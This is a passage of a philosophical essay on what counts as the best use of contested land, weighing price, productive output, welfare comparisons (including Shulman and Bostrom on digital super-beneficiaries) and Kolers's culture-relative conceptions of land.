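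Counting physical output instead of using prices doesn't help much, because deer and bushels can't be added up without some rate of exchange, and each possible rate favours somebody. A bushel of wheat weighs about 27 kilograms and contains roughly twice the calories of the meat on an ordinary deer, or more, so W wins easily on calories, while H wins by eight to one on hides.

An economist has a good answer to this example, which is that the hunters and farmers can trade. If outsiders will exchange a deer for a bushel, the hunters should want the valley ploughed. Use W yields 5 deer and 200 bushels, and by trading 35 bushels for 35 deer they would have 40 deer, as many as they had from hunting, and 165 bushels instead of 10. If a deer fetches ten bushels elsewhere, the farmers should want the valley left to the deer. They could trade 20 of the 40 deer for 200 bushels and have 20 deer and 210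 bushels, which is more of both than ploughing would give them. The relevant price is the one at which people can actually trade. Given that price, the hunters and the farmers can agree on the best use of the valley even if they want to eat completely different things.

This is probably the best argument for price as a common measure, because people can accept it without giving up their own standards. But it works only if the valley has access to a market large enough that its own output won't move the price much, and only if the things people care about are for sale there. Venison usually is, but if the hunters care about hunting in this valley, where their grandparents hunted, imported venison won't replace it. The calculation also leaves out the graves.

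Prices also respond to events that have nothing to do with how anyone uses the land. In *A Reply to My Critics*, the political theorist Chris Armstrong imagines an earthquake that destroys most of the world's sugar cane and so makes the wild sugar beet on his land more valuable. A trader would say that the beet's price should rise, since it now matters more to people who want sugar. Armstrong also objects more generally that exchange value is "rather undiscriminating". It shows that somebody will pay for a change to a resource, and people sometimes pay for changes that do a lot of ecological harm.

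### The best flute-player

Miller defends a version of the output view that does not depend on price. He says people can consume a natural resource, as when they burn coal; enjoy it without using it up, as birdwatchers do; or turn it into something more valuable, as the builders of St Paul's did with Portland stone. Where a resource is for production, he thinks that the main question of justice is who should control it, and that the natural answer is whoever will make the best use of it.

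Miller takes support from Aristotle, who held in the *Politics* that the best flutes should go to the best flute-players. Aristotle doesn't explain why, but Miller assumes the reason is that everyone who hears them play benefits. He suggests that the players may also deserve the flutes indirectly, because they will deserve the applause.

The flute example makes the principle look easier to apply than it is, because in Geach's terms "flute" supplies a standard and "valley" doesn't. The farmers, the hunters and the city's engineers want the valley for different purposes, like people who want the same piece of wood for a flute, a fire and a grave marker. Asking which of them is the most skilled doesn't help to choose between those purposes.

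Miller seems to see this. He says he is not offering the principle as "a complete theory of justice in natural resources", and that need or equality may be the right principle for other kinds of resources. He thinks people should first ask what relationship to a resource they want, and then choose the principle that fits it. In one of his examples, one person wants to keep a patch of land as a nature reserve and another wants to divide it into market gardens, so they disagree about the relationship itself. He counts maintenance and conservation as "use", so a warden could be the best user of the land in one sense and a gardener in another.

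Miller also does not think price can settle such cases between cultures. People might well reject a comparison of two countries' resources based on what each would fetch on an unrestricted world market, because a resource can have spiritual or historic significance in the place where it lies, or be something that all citizens are free to enjoy. By that standard, a country that refused to mine a sacred mountain would count as rich in ore however poor its people were. Miller concludes that market value is not "an objective metric in a culturally plural world". So he defends best use as a principle for some resources but denies that there is a culturally neutral way to value all resources.

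Armstrong doubts the principle even for production. The most productive user will often be whoever already has the best technology, so the rule would tend to give more to those who have most. Applied worldwide, it would probably award mining rights to the most efficient firm regardless of what local people wanted, and Armstrong expects that this would attract charges of neo-colonialism. Sharing the profits would only partly help, because a poor country might prefer to build up its own industry, inefficiently at first, rather than export raw materials forever and collect a share of the proceeds. Miller could reply that the country may become the better user with practice. That may be right, but then the answer depends on how many years one counts, which the principle doesn't specify.

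### Highest and best use

Property appraisers use the term "highest and best use," which the US Department of Justice's *Uniform Appraisal Standards for Federal Land Acquisitions* define as the "highest and most profitable use" to which a property is suited and for which there is a need now or in the reasonably near future. To qualify, a use must be physically possible, legally permissible and financially feasible, and it must result in the highest value.

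Other bodies apply much the same tests with small differences. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Highest & Best Use Principles* (2024), which follows a manual for tax assessors, uses "most productive" instead of "highest value" and adds that appraisers need examine only the most likely and most reasonable alternatives. BC Assessment's *Highest and Best Use Policy*, used in British Columbia, has a fifth test, that the use be reasonably probable. Guidance from Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources uses the greatest net return to the land over a given period as its test. Measuring net return improves on Locke's approach because the appraiser has to subtract labour costs, such as the ploughman's wages.

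In the valley, an appraiser might rule out the computing hardware because no power line could reach it, and the wheat because the crop wouldn't cover its costs. If the law protected burial grounds, the appraiser would have to rule out the reservoir too. The legislature would have put graves ahead of water before the appraisal began, presumably for reasons other than price. Rezoning can instead make a use eligible, as in Mason County, where it changed what could count as the highest and best use of the land without changing the soil.

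The market determines which of the remaining uses counts as best. Under the federal standards, appraisers may not rely on "noneconomic or nonmarket uses". A use counts as economic only if it contributes to the property's market value and there is competitive supply and demand for it in the private market. Conservation could therefore qualify if private buyers were competing for land to conserve, but the meaning of the graves to a community that would never sell them could not be counted.

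These rules suit their purpose, which is to work out a fair payment when the government acquires somebody's land. They also require the appraiser to ignore any use for which the government's own project is the only source of demand, because the owner is entitled to the land's market value, not its value to the government. Some courts award money for the loss of a community's attachment to its land, but as a separate sum. But "best" does not have its everyday meaning in these rules.

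The standards assume that the existing use will ordinarily be the highest and best one, on the ground that owners normally put property to its highest-value use. Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare evidently didn't, but they could accept an appraiser's finding that their fields had a more profitable use and keep farming without contradicting themselves. Some jurisdictions accommodate such owners by taxing farmland, timberland and open space based on current use instead of highest and best use. In return, the owners may have to promise to keep the land as it is for a number of years.

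### Who starts with the title

Suppose only two parties now want the valley. The community that lives there would not sell it for less than 10 million dollars, but could pay only 1 million if it had to buy it. A developer values the valley at 4 million, whoever owns it.

The developer's 4 million isn't enough to buy the land if the community holds the title, and the community's 1 million isn't enough if the developer holds it. Either way, whoever starts with the title keeps the land and counts as the "efficient" user, because the party that values the land more is identified by comparing what the owner would accept with what the other side could pay.

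When price is the measure, the result depends on the gap between what people would accept to give a thing up and what they would pay for it. The two sums are usually close for a sack of wheat, but they can be far apart for land that a whole community depends on. What people would pay is limited by the money they have, while what they would demand has no limit, and nothing else would replace the land. Price is therefore least reliable in disputes over this kind of land, where people most want a common measure.

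The developer may suspect that the 10 million is a bluff, since people lose nothing by exaggerating if they don't expect anybody to meet their price. But Huddleston and Bare turned down a real offer of 26 million dollars, and it is hard to believe they could have raised that much to buy the same fields.

Locke's argument about America was partly about who had title to the land to begin with. Comparing bids can't settle that question, because the bids depend on who already holds title. Locke was more careful about title in England, where he held that no farmer, however productive, could enclose a common without the other commoners' consent, because the law reserved it for their joint use.

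### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few plans for a contested valley would qualify. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, point out that this criterion is no use for deciding lawsuits either, because a lawsuit always has a loser.

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looser criteria in 1939. A change is usually called Kaldor-Hicks efficient if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. This is appealing because a rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would let one stubborn landowner block a reservoir for a million people. Cost-benefit analysis of public projects generally rests on the same idea.

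Glick and Lozada distinguish two tests that this definition treats as one. A change passes the Kaldor test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. It fails the Hicks test if the losers could pay the winners to give up the change and still be better off than if it went ahead. The tests give opposite answers in the valley, although they sound equivalent.

Suppose the community owns the valley and a planner proposes to transfer it to the developer. The developer gains 4 million and the community would need 10 million in compensation, so the transfer fails the Kaldor test. But the community would have to offer the developer 4 million to stop the transfer, and it has only 1 million to offer, so the transfer passes the Hicks test.

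If the developer owns the valley and the planner proposes to give it back to the community, the transfer again fails the Kaldor test and passes the Hicks test. It fails the Kaldor test because the community could pay only 1 million and the developer would need 4 million. It passes the Hicks test because the developer could offer at most 4 million to stop the transfer and the community would want 10 million to give up the valley. A planner who required a transfer to pass the Kaldor test, or both tests, would therefore leave the valley with its current owner. A planner who relied on the Hicks test alone would transfer it to the other party and then have the same reason to transfer it back.

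Glick and Lozada conclude that all such measures are biased towards people who are already wealthy, and they link the use of efficiency in American law to conservative funding and politics. The politics doesn't bear on whether the tests are sound, and Glick and Lozada's logical objections arise even when they assume fully rational people and a market for everything. The philosopher Avery Kolers makes the more basic objection that efficiency criteria take one culture's idea of land for granted.

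Supporters sometimes reply that gains and losses will even out over many decisions, so that nearly everyone ends up ahead. This is plausible if losses fall more or less at random, but much less so if planners keep choosing the cheapest valley, because the people who live in cheap valleys tend to be poor and will lose again next time.

### Derek's book

In the 1970s the legal scholar Richard Posner went further, arguing that judges should aim to maximise the wealth of society, meaning the total value of everything in it as measured by what people would pay for things they lack and demand to give up things they own. In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) called this "an ethically attractive guide to social policy".

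Posner's case for wealth as the standard was partly that people in a market grow rich by supplying what others want, and rarely capture the whole benefit. A buyer who would have paid ten dollars for a sack of wheat and gets it for six is four dollars better off. Wealth is also easier to measure than happiness, and Posner thought that using it as the standard gave property more protection. If a thief enjoys a stolen necklace more than its owner did, the theft may increase total happiness, but it doesn't increase wealth unless the thief would also have paid more for the necklace. Elsewhere Posner argued that people consent to rules that make society richer, even though some decisions will go against them, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket consents to the risk of losing and has no complaint if it loses.

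In *Is Wealth a Value?*, Ronald Dworkin (1980) asks whether an increase in wealth makes a society better in any respect. In his example, Derek would sell a book for two dollars, and Amartya would pay three dollars for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, without compensating Derek. By Posner's definition, society is now a dollar richer. Dworkin then adds that Derek is poor and ill, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. Dworkin asks whether the result is any improvement, even a slight one that Derek's loss outweighs, rather than whether the tyrant should have acted. He thinks the result is plainly no improvement.

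Posner's supporters can object that the case is unrealistic. Tyrants don't know what a book is worth to its owner, people who fear confiscation stop producing things, and Amartya could have just bought the book. These are good reasons for leaving such matters to the market, but they don't show what is good about the extra dollar. If wealth were valuable in itself, there should be some good to weigh against Derek's misery, and it is hard to say what that would be.

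A more promising claim is that wealth is good as a means to other things, such as welfare or freedom. Dworkin accepts that this is a different claim, but it needs evidence that more wealth brings more of those things. It also makes them the standard, so they take priority over wealth where the two diverge, as in Derek's case. Dworkin also thinks Posner argues in a circle by trying to derive people's basic rights from wealth maximisation, since what people would pay or accept depends on which rights they already have. The valley raises the same problem, because a judge can't give it to whoever values it most without first deciding whether the community values it at 10 million or 1 million, and that depends on who owns it.

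Consent does little to justify the price standard either. People who buy lottery tickets knowingly choose to play, but the hunters never agreed to live under a rule that gives land to the highest bidder. They would have had good reason to refuse, since they have little money to bid with.

### Where price still works

Dworkin's argument leaves much of the everyday case for price intact. If the developer could make 15 million dollars from the valley, offered the community 12 million and the community freely accepted, each side would judge the exchange an improvement by its own standard, without needing to believe that price was the correct measure of anything. Unlike hypothetical compensation, actual compensation lets the people who lose the land decide whether the money makes up for it. Others may still lose, including the otters and any descendants who would have wanted the valley. Some sales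 are also less free than they look, as Derek's need for medicine shows.

People can also use prices to see what they are giving up. If the community keeps the valley, it forgoes the developer's $4 million, and it may decide differently once it knows what schools or medicine that money would buy. The city can likewise compare the cost of flooding the valley with the cost of repairing its leaking pipes. This information is useful under almost any standard.

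Output can likewise settle only some comparisons. A plan that yielded 45 deer and 210 bushels would be worth more than either H or W at any positive prices, and both the hunters and the farmers could welcome it, provided it did not affect anything that neither group had listed as output.

Using price to weigh one person's wants against another's is harder to justify. The hunters aren't obliged to rank their valley by the developer's offer just because the offer is public. A dollar also counts the same whether it comes from Amartya, who has many, or from Derek, who has few. People who find that unacceptable usually propose to count welfare instead.

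## Welfare as the common measure

In Dworkin's example, society became a dollar richer and Derek still couldn't buy his medicine. People who measure land use by welfare think the same problem can arise with any kind of wealth. Money matters because of what it does for people, and wheat matters because people eat it. A full granary that nobody would ever open would be worth nothing. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) lists wealth among the things that are valuable only as a means, whereas wellbeing, or welfare, is what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it.

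This makes welfare look like the standard that underlies the others. It explains why food is a good measure of land use in a famine and a poor one in a glut, and why a dollar does more for Derek than for Amartya. It also seems fair, because the hunters' grief counts on the same terms as the farmers' hunger, and nobody has to decide which group is more civilised. Shulman and Bostrom would apply the same rule to machines. They suggest that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

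Happier Lives Institute points out that every plausible ethical view gives welfare some weight. Welfarism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as the view that well-being is the only value, goes much further. The farmers need something close to welfarism, because otherwise the hunters can accept that wheat would produce more welfare and reply that something else matters more. Comparing how much welfare the two uses produce also requires an account of what welfare is, a way to compare it between beings, and a rule for adding it up.

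### What makes a life go well

Most philosophers sort accounts of welfare into the three kinds Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984. In Parfit's wording, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces, hedonistic theories hold that the best thing for someone is whatever would make his life happiest. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is whatever would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and that this doesn't depend entirely on people's attitudes.

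Suppose the hunters have moved away permanently, and the city floods their graves and they never find out. A hedonist would say they have lost nothing, because they feel no worse. On a desire theory they have lost something, since they wanted the graves to stay dry. On an objective list theory, the answer depends on which goods the theory lists.

Armstrong accepts that the choice of a theory of welfare determines which attachments to land and resources count. He imagines someone who would be sorry if a fish called the sarcastic fringehead went extinct, but only because they enjoy joking about its name. A desire theorist may have to treat this as grounds for a claim on how people use the fish's waters, and a hedonist would be in a similar position. Armstrong prefers a largely objective list that includes health, friendship, achievement, autonomy, play and the appreciation of beauty, because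 it can separate attachments central to a good life from mere preferences.

But someone has to choose what goes on the list. If it included autonomy and play but left out keeping faith with one's ancestors, the hunters would see it as a description of what city people like. A desire theory avoids this problem by counting whatever people want, but for the same reason it gives no grounds for dismissing the man with the fish.

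The theories diverge even more over machines. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that digital minds may lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires. Such minds would count for little on a hedonistic theory but possibly for a great deal on a desire theory. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. Most of them doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience, though Caviola and Saad suspect that the respondents underrated the arguments on the other side.

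### Two minds on one scale

People often compare each other's welfare. They readily say, for example, that a man with a crushed leg is worse off than a man with a grazed knee. Explaining what makes such a comparison correct is harder, especially on a desire theory.

Suppose a hunter's score for losing her valley is 0 and her score for keeping it is 10. She could also move to a similar valley upstream, and she is indifferent between moving for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping her own valley and a 60% chance of losing it. The standard theory of choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, then gives the move a score of 4, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives 0, 400 and 1,000, which predict exactly the same choices. So a farmer whose best outcome scores 1,000 doesn't necessarily care more than a hunter whose best outcome scores 10. As Shulman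 and Bostrom explain, this method defines the strength of a preference only in relation to the same agent's other preferences.

One remedy is to rescale everybody's scores so that each agent counts equally. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then get as much weight as a complex mind, and that the method leaves out the emotional signs we ordinarily use to judge how much somebody wants something. Weights could instead reflect what each party could secure by bargaining, which would suit the city better than the hunters, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes close to "might makes right".

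Hedonists can at least say that they are comparing how good or bad experiences feel, but they still need a way to measure this. Animal welfare scientists can assess how well an individual animal is doing, but Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, notes that there is no established method for comparing the results between individuals. The problem is particularly serious when the animals belong to different species.

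An online essay, *increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*, proposes a middle position. If one brain's welfare can be compared at different times, then the welfare of two identical brains must be comparable too. The less alike two minds are, the wider the range of reasonable comparisons becomes, until there may be no limits at all. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the welfare of the hunters and farmers, whose brains are much the same, can be compared far more precisely than that of either group and a data centre.

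### A hundred people or a thousand digital minds

Suppose the valley can support either 100 people at welfare 10 or 1,000 digital minds at welfare 2. A life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the one living it. Suppose also, for now, that a unit of welfare is the same amount for a person as for a digital mind.

The digital minds have more total welfare than the people (2,000 compared with 1,000) but a lower average (2 compared with 10). Anyone who wants the most total welfare will therefore choose the minds, and anyone who wants the highest average will choose the people, even though both treat every being impartially.

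When the average covers more than the valley, the better use of the valley can depend on how well people elsewhere are doing, even if nothing that happens in the valley affects them. Suppose a million people live elsewhere at an average welfare of 1. Putting the 100 people in the valley raises the world average to about 1.0009, and putting the 1,000 minds there raises it to about 1.0010, so the minds are now the better use. If the people elsewhere average 5, the minds would lower the world average and the 100 people would raise it, so the 100 people would be the better use.

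Giving priority to the worse off doesn't favor the people either. One way to give that priority is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare, so that each extra unit matters less the more a being already has. The people then score about 316 and the minds about 1,414. The minds win by more than before because each mind is worse off than each person.

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If the 100 people already live in the valley and would die to make room for the minds, each of them loses 10. If nobody builds the minds, no one misses out. The people therefore have a strong claim to stay, although it is weaker against the gradual replacement Shiller proposes, which would cut nobody's life short.

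Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view has implications most people reject, such as that the present generation has no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. (Different policies lead to different people being born, so hardly anyone in the far future could complain that a policy had made them worse off.) They think weaker versions, which give extra weight to people who already exist, may appeal more widely. In the valley, the inhabitants' welfare would outweigh the alternative only if each unit counted more than twice. If each unit counted three times, the totals would be 3,000 to 2,000 in their favor.

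The person-affecting argument also stops applying once the minds exist. If the company has already built them and the question is whether to switch them off, both groups stand to lose, and the minds stand to lose more in total. The result therefore depends heavily on which group is there first, much as the result under price depended on who held the title.

All these results assume that a unit of digital welfare equals a unit of human welfare. If it is worth less than half as much, the digital minds' total falls below 1,000 and the people's use is better even on the total view. When nobody knows how to compare the two kinds of mind to within a factor of two, the totals can't show which use is better.

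### The utility monster

The minds in this example are individually worse off than the people. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a more alarming rival, a "utility monster" who gains enormously more from any sacrifice others make than they lose by it. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, then seems to require that humanity "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Nozick thought this was plainly unacceptable and counted against the theory.

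For decades, utilitarians could reply that no "utility monster" exists and that nobody can properly imagine one. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people may be able to build one. They consider the word "monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" instead, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They list nine ways digital minds might become this efficient.

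Several reasons to think digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources hold on almost any theory of welfare. Digital minds may need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten of them running for a year, that would be a powerful reason to favour them when energy is scarce. They may also think faster than humans. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year.

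Other ways for designed minds to have more welfare than humans depend on the theory of welfare. On a hedonistic view, engineers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure, and might also make pleasures far more intense. Natural selection may have favored pain that is stronger than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain as much from any single meal. Designed minds needn't have that imbalance. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a mind could have desires that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. On an objective list view, it might have more knowledge, more elaborate achievements, and deeper friendships than any human could.

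The size of minds also matters. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, the most efficient choice is a vast number of tiny minds, and insects may already outweigh humanity in total welfare. If welfare grows faster, the most efficient choice is a few giant minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be roughly human.

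"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" concludes that a wide range of popular theories of welfare make super-beneficiaries feasible once technology is mature. These theories all imply that some digital minds would get more welfare than humans from the same resources, but they differ on which minds. A hedonist might fill a valley with blissful minds that never do anything, while a desire theorist might fill it with minds that are content as long as there are fourteen stars. An objective-list theorist might consider both a terrible use of the valley.

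*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the paper conflates a single being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so collectively. The complaint is fair about reproduction, the first item on the list of nine, because being easy to copy makes digital minds numerous without making them efficient. It is less fair about needing few resources. Each digital mind in the valley gets only 2 units of welfare, but it needs a tenth of the land that a person needs, so it gets twice as much welfare from each acre. The distinction still matters to anyone who thinks that small benefits to many can't simply add up to outweigh a large loss to one.

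The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey mostly expected individual super-beneficiaries to matter little at first. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare. The most common answer was zero. Some doubted that "1,000 times" a human's capacity for welfare means anything. Yet the median respondent expected digital minds collectively to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, so on these forecasts the pressure on humanity's share would come from the number of digital minds. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

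### What super-beneficiaries could claim

Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian view implies that, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans ought to give them all their resources and perish if humans are no longer useful. They note that many ethical theories reject this. Some of these theories allow people to give away everything they own but don't require it, and forbid taking what belongs to others.

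But Shulman and Bostrom don't think other theories avoid the problem. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds qualify. If the minds can multiply quickly, the payment will eventually fall below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead directs its money to where it does the most good, it may have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind. It could limit how many minds anyone may create, but that would restrict a freedom that humans enjoy. It could also favour humans openly, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

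The paper proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. From a total utilitarian standpoint, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. The paper suggests that ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. It also suggests that preserving human property and privileges on these terms could be defensible as a practical compromise, whether or not fundamental moral theory would support it. The paper therefore leaves open whether humans must give way or are entitled to stay.

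The compromise is attractive only when there is an astronomical amount to share. In a valley that supports 100 people, 0.01% of the land would support a hundredth of a person. The hunters would need a share of the wealth from elsewhere, and they would have to want wealth instead of the valley.

One could also avoid the conflict by never creating such beings. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, accepts that people might have some duty to create them but argues that a stronger duty overrides it. An ever-growing population of AI super-beneficiaries would use up the rare earth metals that their hardware needs, endangering both itself and humanity. This argument appeals to welfare to oppose creating the beings that seem to use resources most efficiently. However, it depends heavily on present methods of making computers, and it might not apply to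 a population that stayed small or recycled its metals.

### Empty stars

Locke called land left to nature "waste". In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applies the word to most of the universe, where "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". He argues that an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with worthwhile lives, so every year of delay in settling the stars means fewer such lives.

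Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost by delay in using the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

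Even so, Bostrom doesn't recommend haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. For a total utilitarian, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that humanity never reaches the stars is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years.

Describing the starlight as wasted requires a theory of population, although the physics is the same on any theory of value. Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, that a life doesn't count for less because many others exist, and that future welfare doesn't count for much less than present welfare. He notes that hedonism isn't required and that the assumptions can be loosened somewhat. On a person-affecting view, however, nobody loses anything when a possible person never comes to exist, so starlight is wasted only if somebody who exists could have used it. Bostrom thinks some people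 alive today might be able to use it if medicine extended their lives far enough. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have more reason to hurry than a total utilitarian, and would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive die of old age before they can benefit.

A developer who calls the valley underused because it could hold a thousand minds makes Bostrom's assumption on a smaller scale. The hunters can accept that number and still ask who is worse off while the minds remain unbuilt.

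### Equal access to wellbeing

Total welfare doesn't measure how welfare is distributed. Armstrong instead wants natural resources to promote equal access to wellbeing for people everywhere. Basic rights come first, so nobody may redistribute what a person needs to subsist. Beyond that, the benefits and burdens of resources should be shared in whatever way makes people's overall access to wellbeing more equal.

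Using welfare as the measure differs from giving everyone an equal share of resources. Armstrong observes in *Natural Resources* that a person with a debilitating illness may need more resources to reach the same level of welfare. Resources are also only one source of welfare. Dividing their benefits equally would transfer wealth from Nigeria, which has plenty of natural resources and many poor people, to Switzerland, which has few of either.

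Miller objects that the principle gives little guidance about who should control a particular resource. In his example, Alan is happiest tending a nature reserve, Brenda likes shopping and Colin lives for his friends. Nobody can tell whether it is just for Alan to have the reserve without first working out how all three are doing. And someone who wanted people to have equal access to welfare throughout their lives wouldn't hand out land or coal, since most people can't do anything with a coal seam. It would be safer to pay everyone a basic income in small, regular amounts and let whoever can make the best use of the coal have it.

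Armstrong could say that he means countries rather than individuals. Miller agrees that this helps, but replies that how much a resource adds to a country's welfare still depends on its people's ability to use it. Armstrong's better reply is that some background principle is unavoidable. When local people want to go on enjoying a place and outsiders could make something valuable from it, Miller's approach doesn't obviously settle which relationship to the place should prevail. Armstrong would ask how each outcome affects people's access to wellbeing, including how equal that access is. He admits he has no general answer when a little more inequality would bring a lot more welfare.

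Miller seems right that the principle can't determine an owner by itself. In the valley, it might forbid a reservoir that left the hunters much worse off than the city, but it would allow one if the city paid them enough to make up the difference. Margaret Moore (2021), in *Armstrong’s Resource-egalitarian theory and attachment*, thinks a welfare standard misrepresents attachment to land here. People care about the particular place where they live, in a way that a driver doesn't care which fuel she uses. Nobody would expect to settle the conflict over Jerusalem by offering one side a different city. Moore also complains that Armstrong never explains how to tell when two people's different opportunities for welfare are equal.

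Armstrong answers that being deeply attached to a place doesn't make a person's life matter more than anyone else's. That is a good reason not to give the hunters unlimited claims against people who are worse off. But it doesn't show that money could replace the valley. If nothing else could restore the hunters' welfare, Armstrong's principle would protect them, but because of their psychology. If a drug could make them just as content in a city flat, a hedonist would have no further objection to the move.

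### Correct for everyone, or one more standard

Some claims about welfare may well be true no matter who is judging. If a use of the valley would leave everyone it could affect in agony and benefit nobody, that seems to be a reason against it, and a hunter who denied this would be making a mistake. Sceptics such as Street would say that this depends on what people care about, and an artificial mind might not care about welfare at all. But at least among human beings, the claim is about as secure as any claim about value.

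The farmers must also show that welfare outranks everything else, and that one theory of it, one way of comparing it and one rule for combining it are correct. Each of these choices can change which use of the valley ranks highest. The choices may have right answers even though people disagree about them, since people have disagreed about many questions that turned out to have one. But until somebody knows those answers, the farmers can't say that the hunters are mistaken to reject a particular total.

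Treating every being's welfare alike is also a substantive moral position. It does not favour farmers over hunters as such, but it does favour whoever can produce the most welfare from a given piece of land, and the hunters may not accept that this gives anyone a better claim. They may also think they owe it to the dead to tend the graves, whether or not this makes anyone's life better. A welfarist can count how bad they would feel if they stopped, but the hunters' reason for tending the graves would be the obligation, not the wish to avoid feeling bad.

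## Each way of life as its own measure

An outsider can rank the uses of the valley by price, output or welfare without knowing much about how the hunters see it. Avery Kolers thinks that the parties to disputes like this one disagree first about what land is. In *Land, Conflict, and Justice*, Kolers calls a culture's conception of land its ethnogeography, which includes beliefs about what land is, what makes it valuable and how people interact with it.

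In the Anglo-American ethnogeography, land is either a resource or waste. Kolers allows that this view may be sensible as far as it goes, but people who grow up with it rarely notice that there are others. People can also live under this view without agreeing with it. A farmer who thinks of her fields as a trust from her ancestors still needs a deed and pays tax on the fields' assessed value.

Kolers proposes plenitude, or fullness, as a test for territorial claims that is meant to avoid assuming any one conception of land. A place has empirical plenitude if it is internally varied and distinct from the places around it. A city, for example, has different streets, buildings and trades. If a war reduces it to rubble, the site may hold as many objects as before, but it is empty in this sense. A group has intentional plenitude when it plans to achieve, maintain or improve this fullness in perpetuity.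 It might do that by keeping people out of a forest or fishery to protect it.

Whether a place looks full depends on who is looking. Kolers admits he sees little diversity when driving through rural Kentucky or walking through the City of the Dead in Cairo, though other people see a lot there. But he thinks fullness is more than a matter of opinion, because people who know a place can map it, grow certain crops there and solve its drainage problems, and a third party can check whether they succeed. He would therefore start settling a territorial dispute by asking what is there and seeing who knows, rather than by asking who believes the place is sacred.

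Kolers (2017), in *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, applies this idea to the Nukak, a nomadic people of the Colombian Amazon. Kolers cites research by Gustavo Politis, who found that the Nukak's camping creates the rich patches of forest they move between. All their waste is biodegradable, and after they leave, it turns the old campsite into a "wild orchard" of edible plants. An outsider might think these patches are naturally rich. A court that divided one among settlers who wanted it for its natural richness would be giving away the product of the Nukak's work in their absence.

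The orchards are better evidence against Locke's facts than against his standard. Locke thought that labour gives people a claim to land, so he could have accepted that the Nukak had earned one if he had known about the orchards. Kolers makes the more radical point that whether land counts as empty depends on the observer's ethnogeography. Nukak visitors would see an industrial city as a wasteland because they would find nothing to eat and nowhere to sleep.

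### A bar that nobody can fail

Some philosophers hold that a people has a right to its territory only if it uses the land well enough. Kolers objects that they face a dilemma about how much to require. A standard high enough for nomads to fail would let other people take their land, even though this would end their way of life and often their lives. But if the standard is so low that nobody can fail it, merely being on the land is enough to have a right to it.

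Modern writers have tried to set a humane standard of land use for territorial claims. David Miller asks that claimants enhance the material value of the territory, and the political theorist Tamar Meisels asks for built infrastructure. Kolers thinks that lowering the standard has the unintended effect of admitting groups that contaminate the soil with uranium waste or blow the tops off mountains to reach coal, while the Nukak still get no credit for making the forest more productive.

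This is a strong objection to a bar based on output or buildings. It is less clearly an objection to having any bar, because someone could set one that nomads pass and polluters fail. Kolers tries to do this himself. In his account, a group that fails to achieve plenitude has no territorial right, but the group is judged by its own idea of what a full place would be.

Kolers also reverses the order of Locke's argument. Locke reasoned from who used land best to who had a right to it, whereas Kolers holds that, at least within limits, the best use of a place depends on who has the right to it. Those limits presumably rule out uses like the uranium dump. Anybody who claims a place because of superior use has to show that the people they exclude are no worse off, and that requires a measure of value everyone shares. Colonisers and colonised peoples disagree about, among other things, whether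 short-term economic productivity is such a measure.

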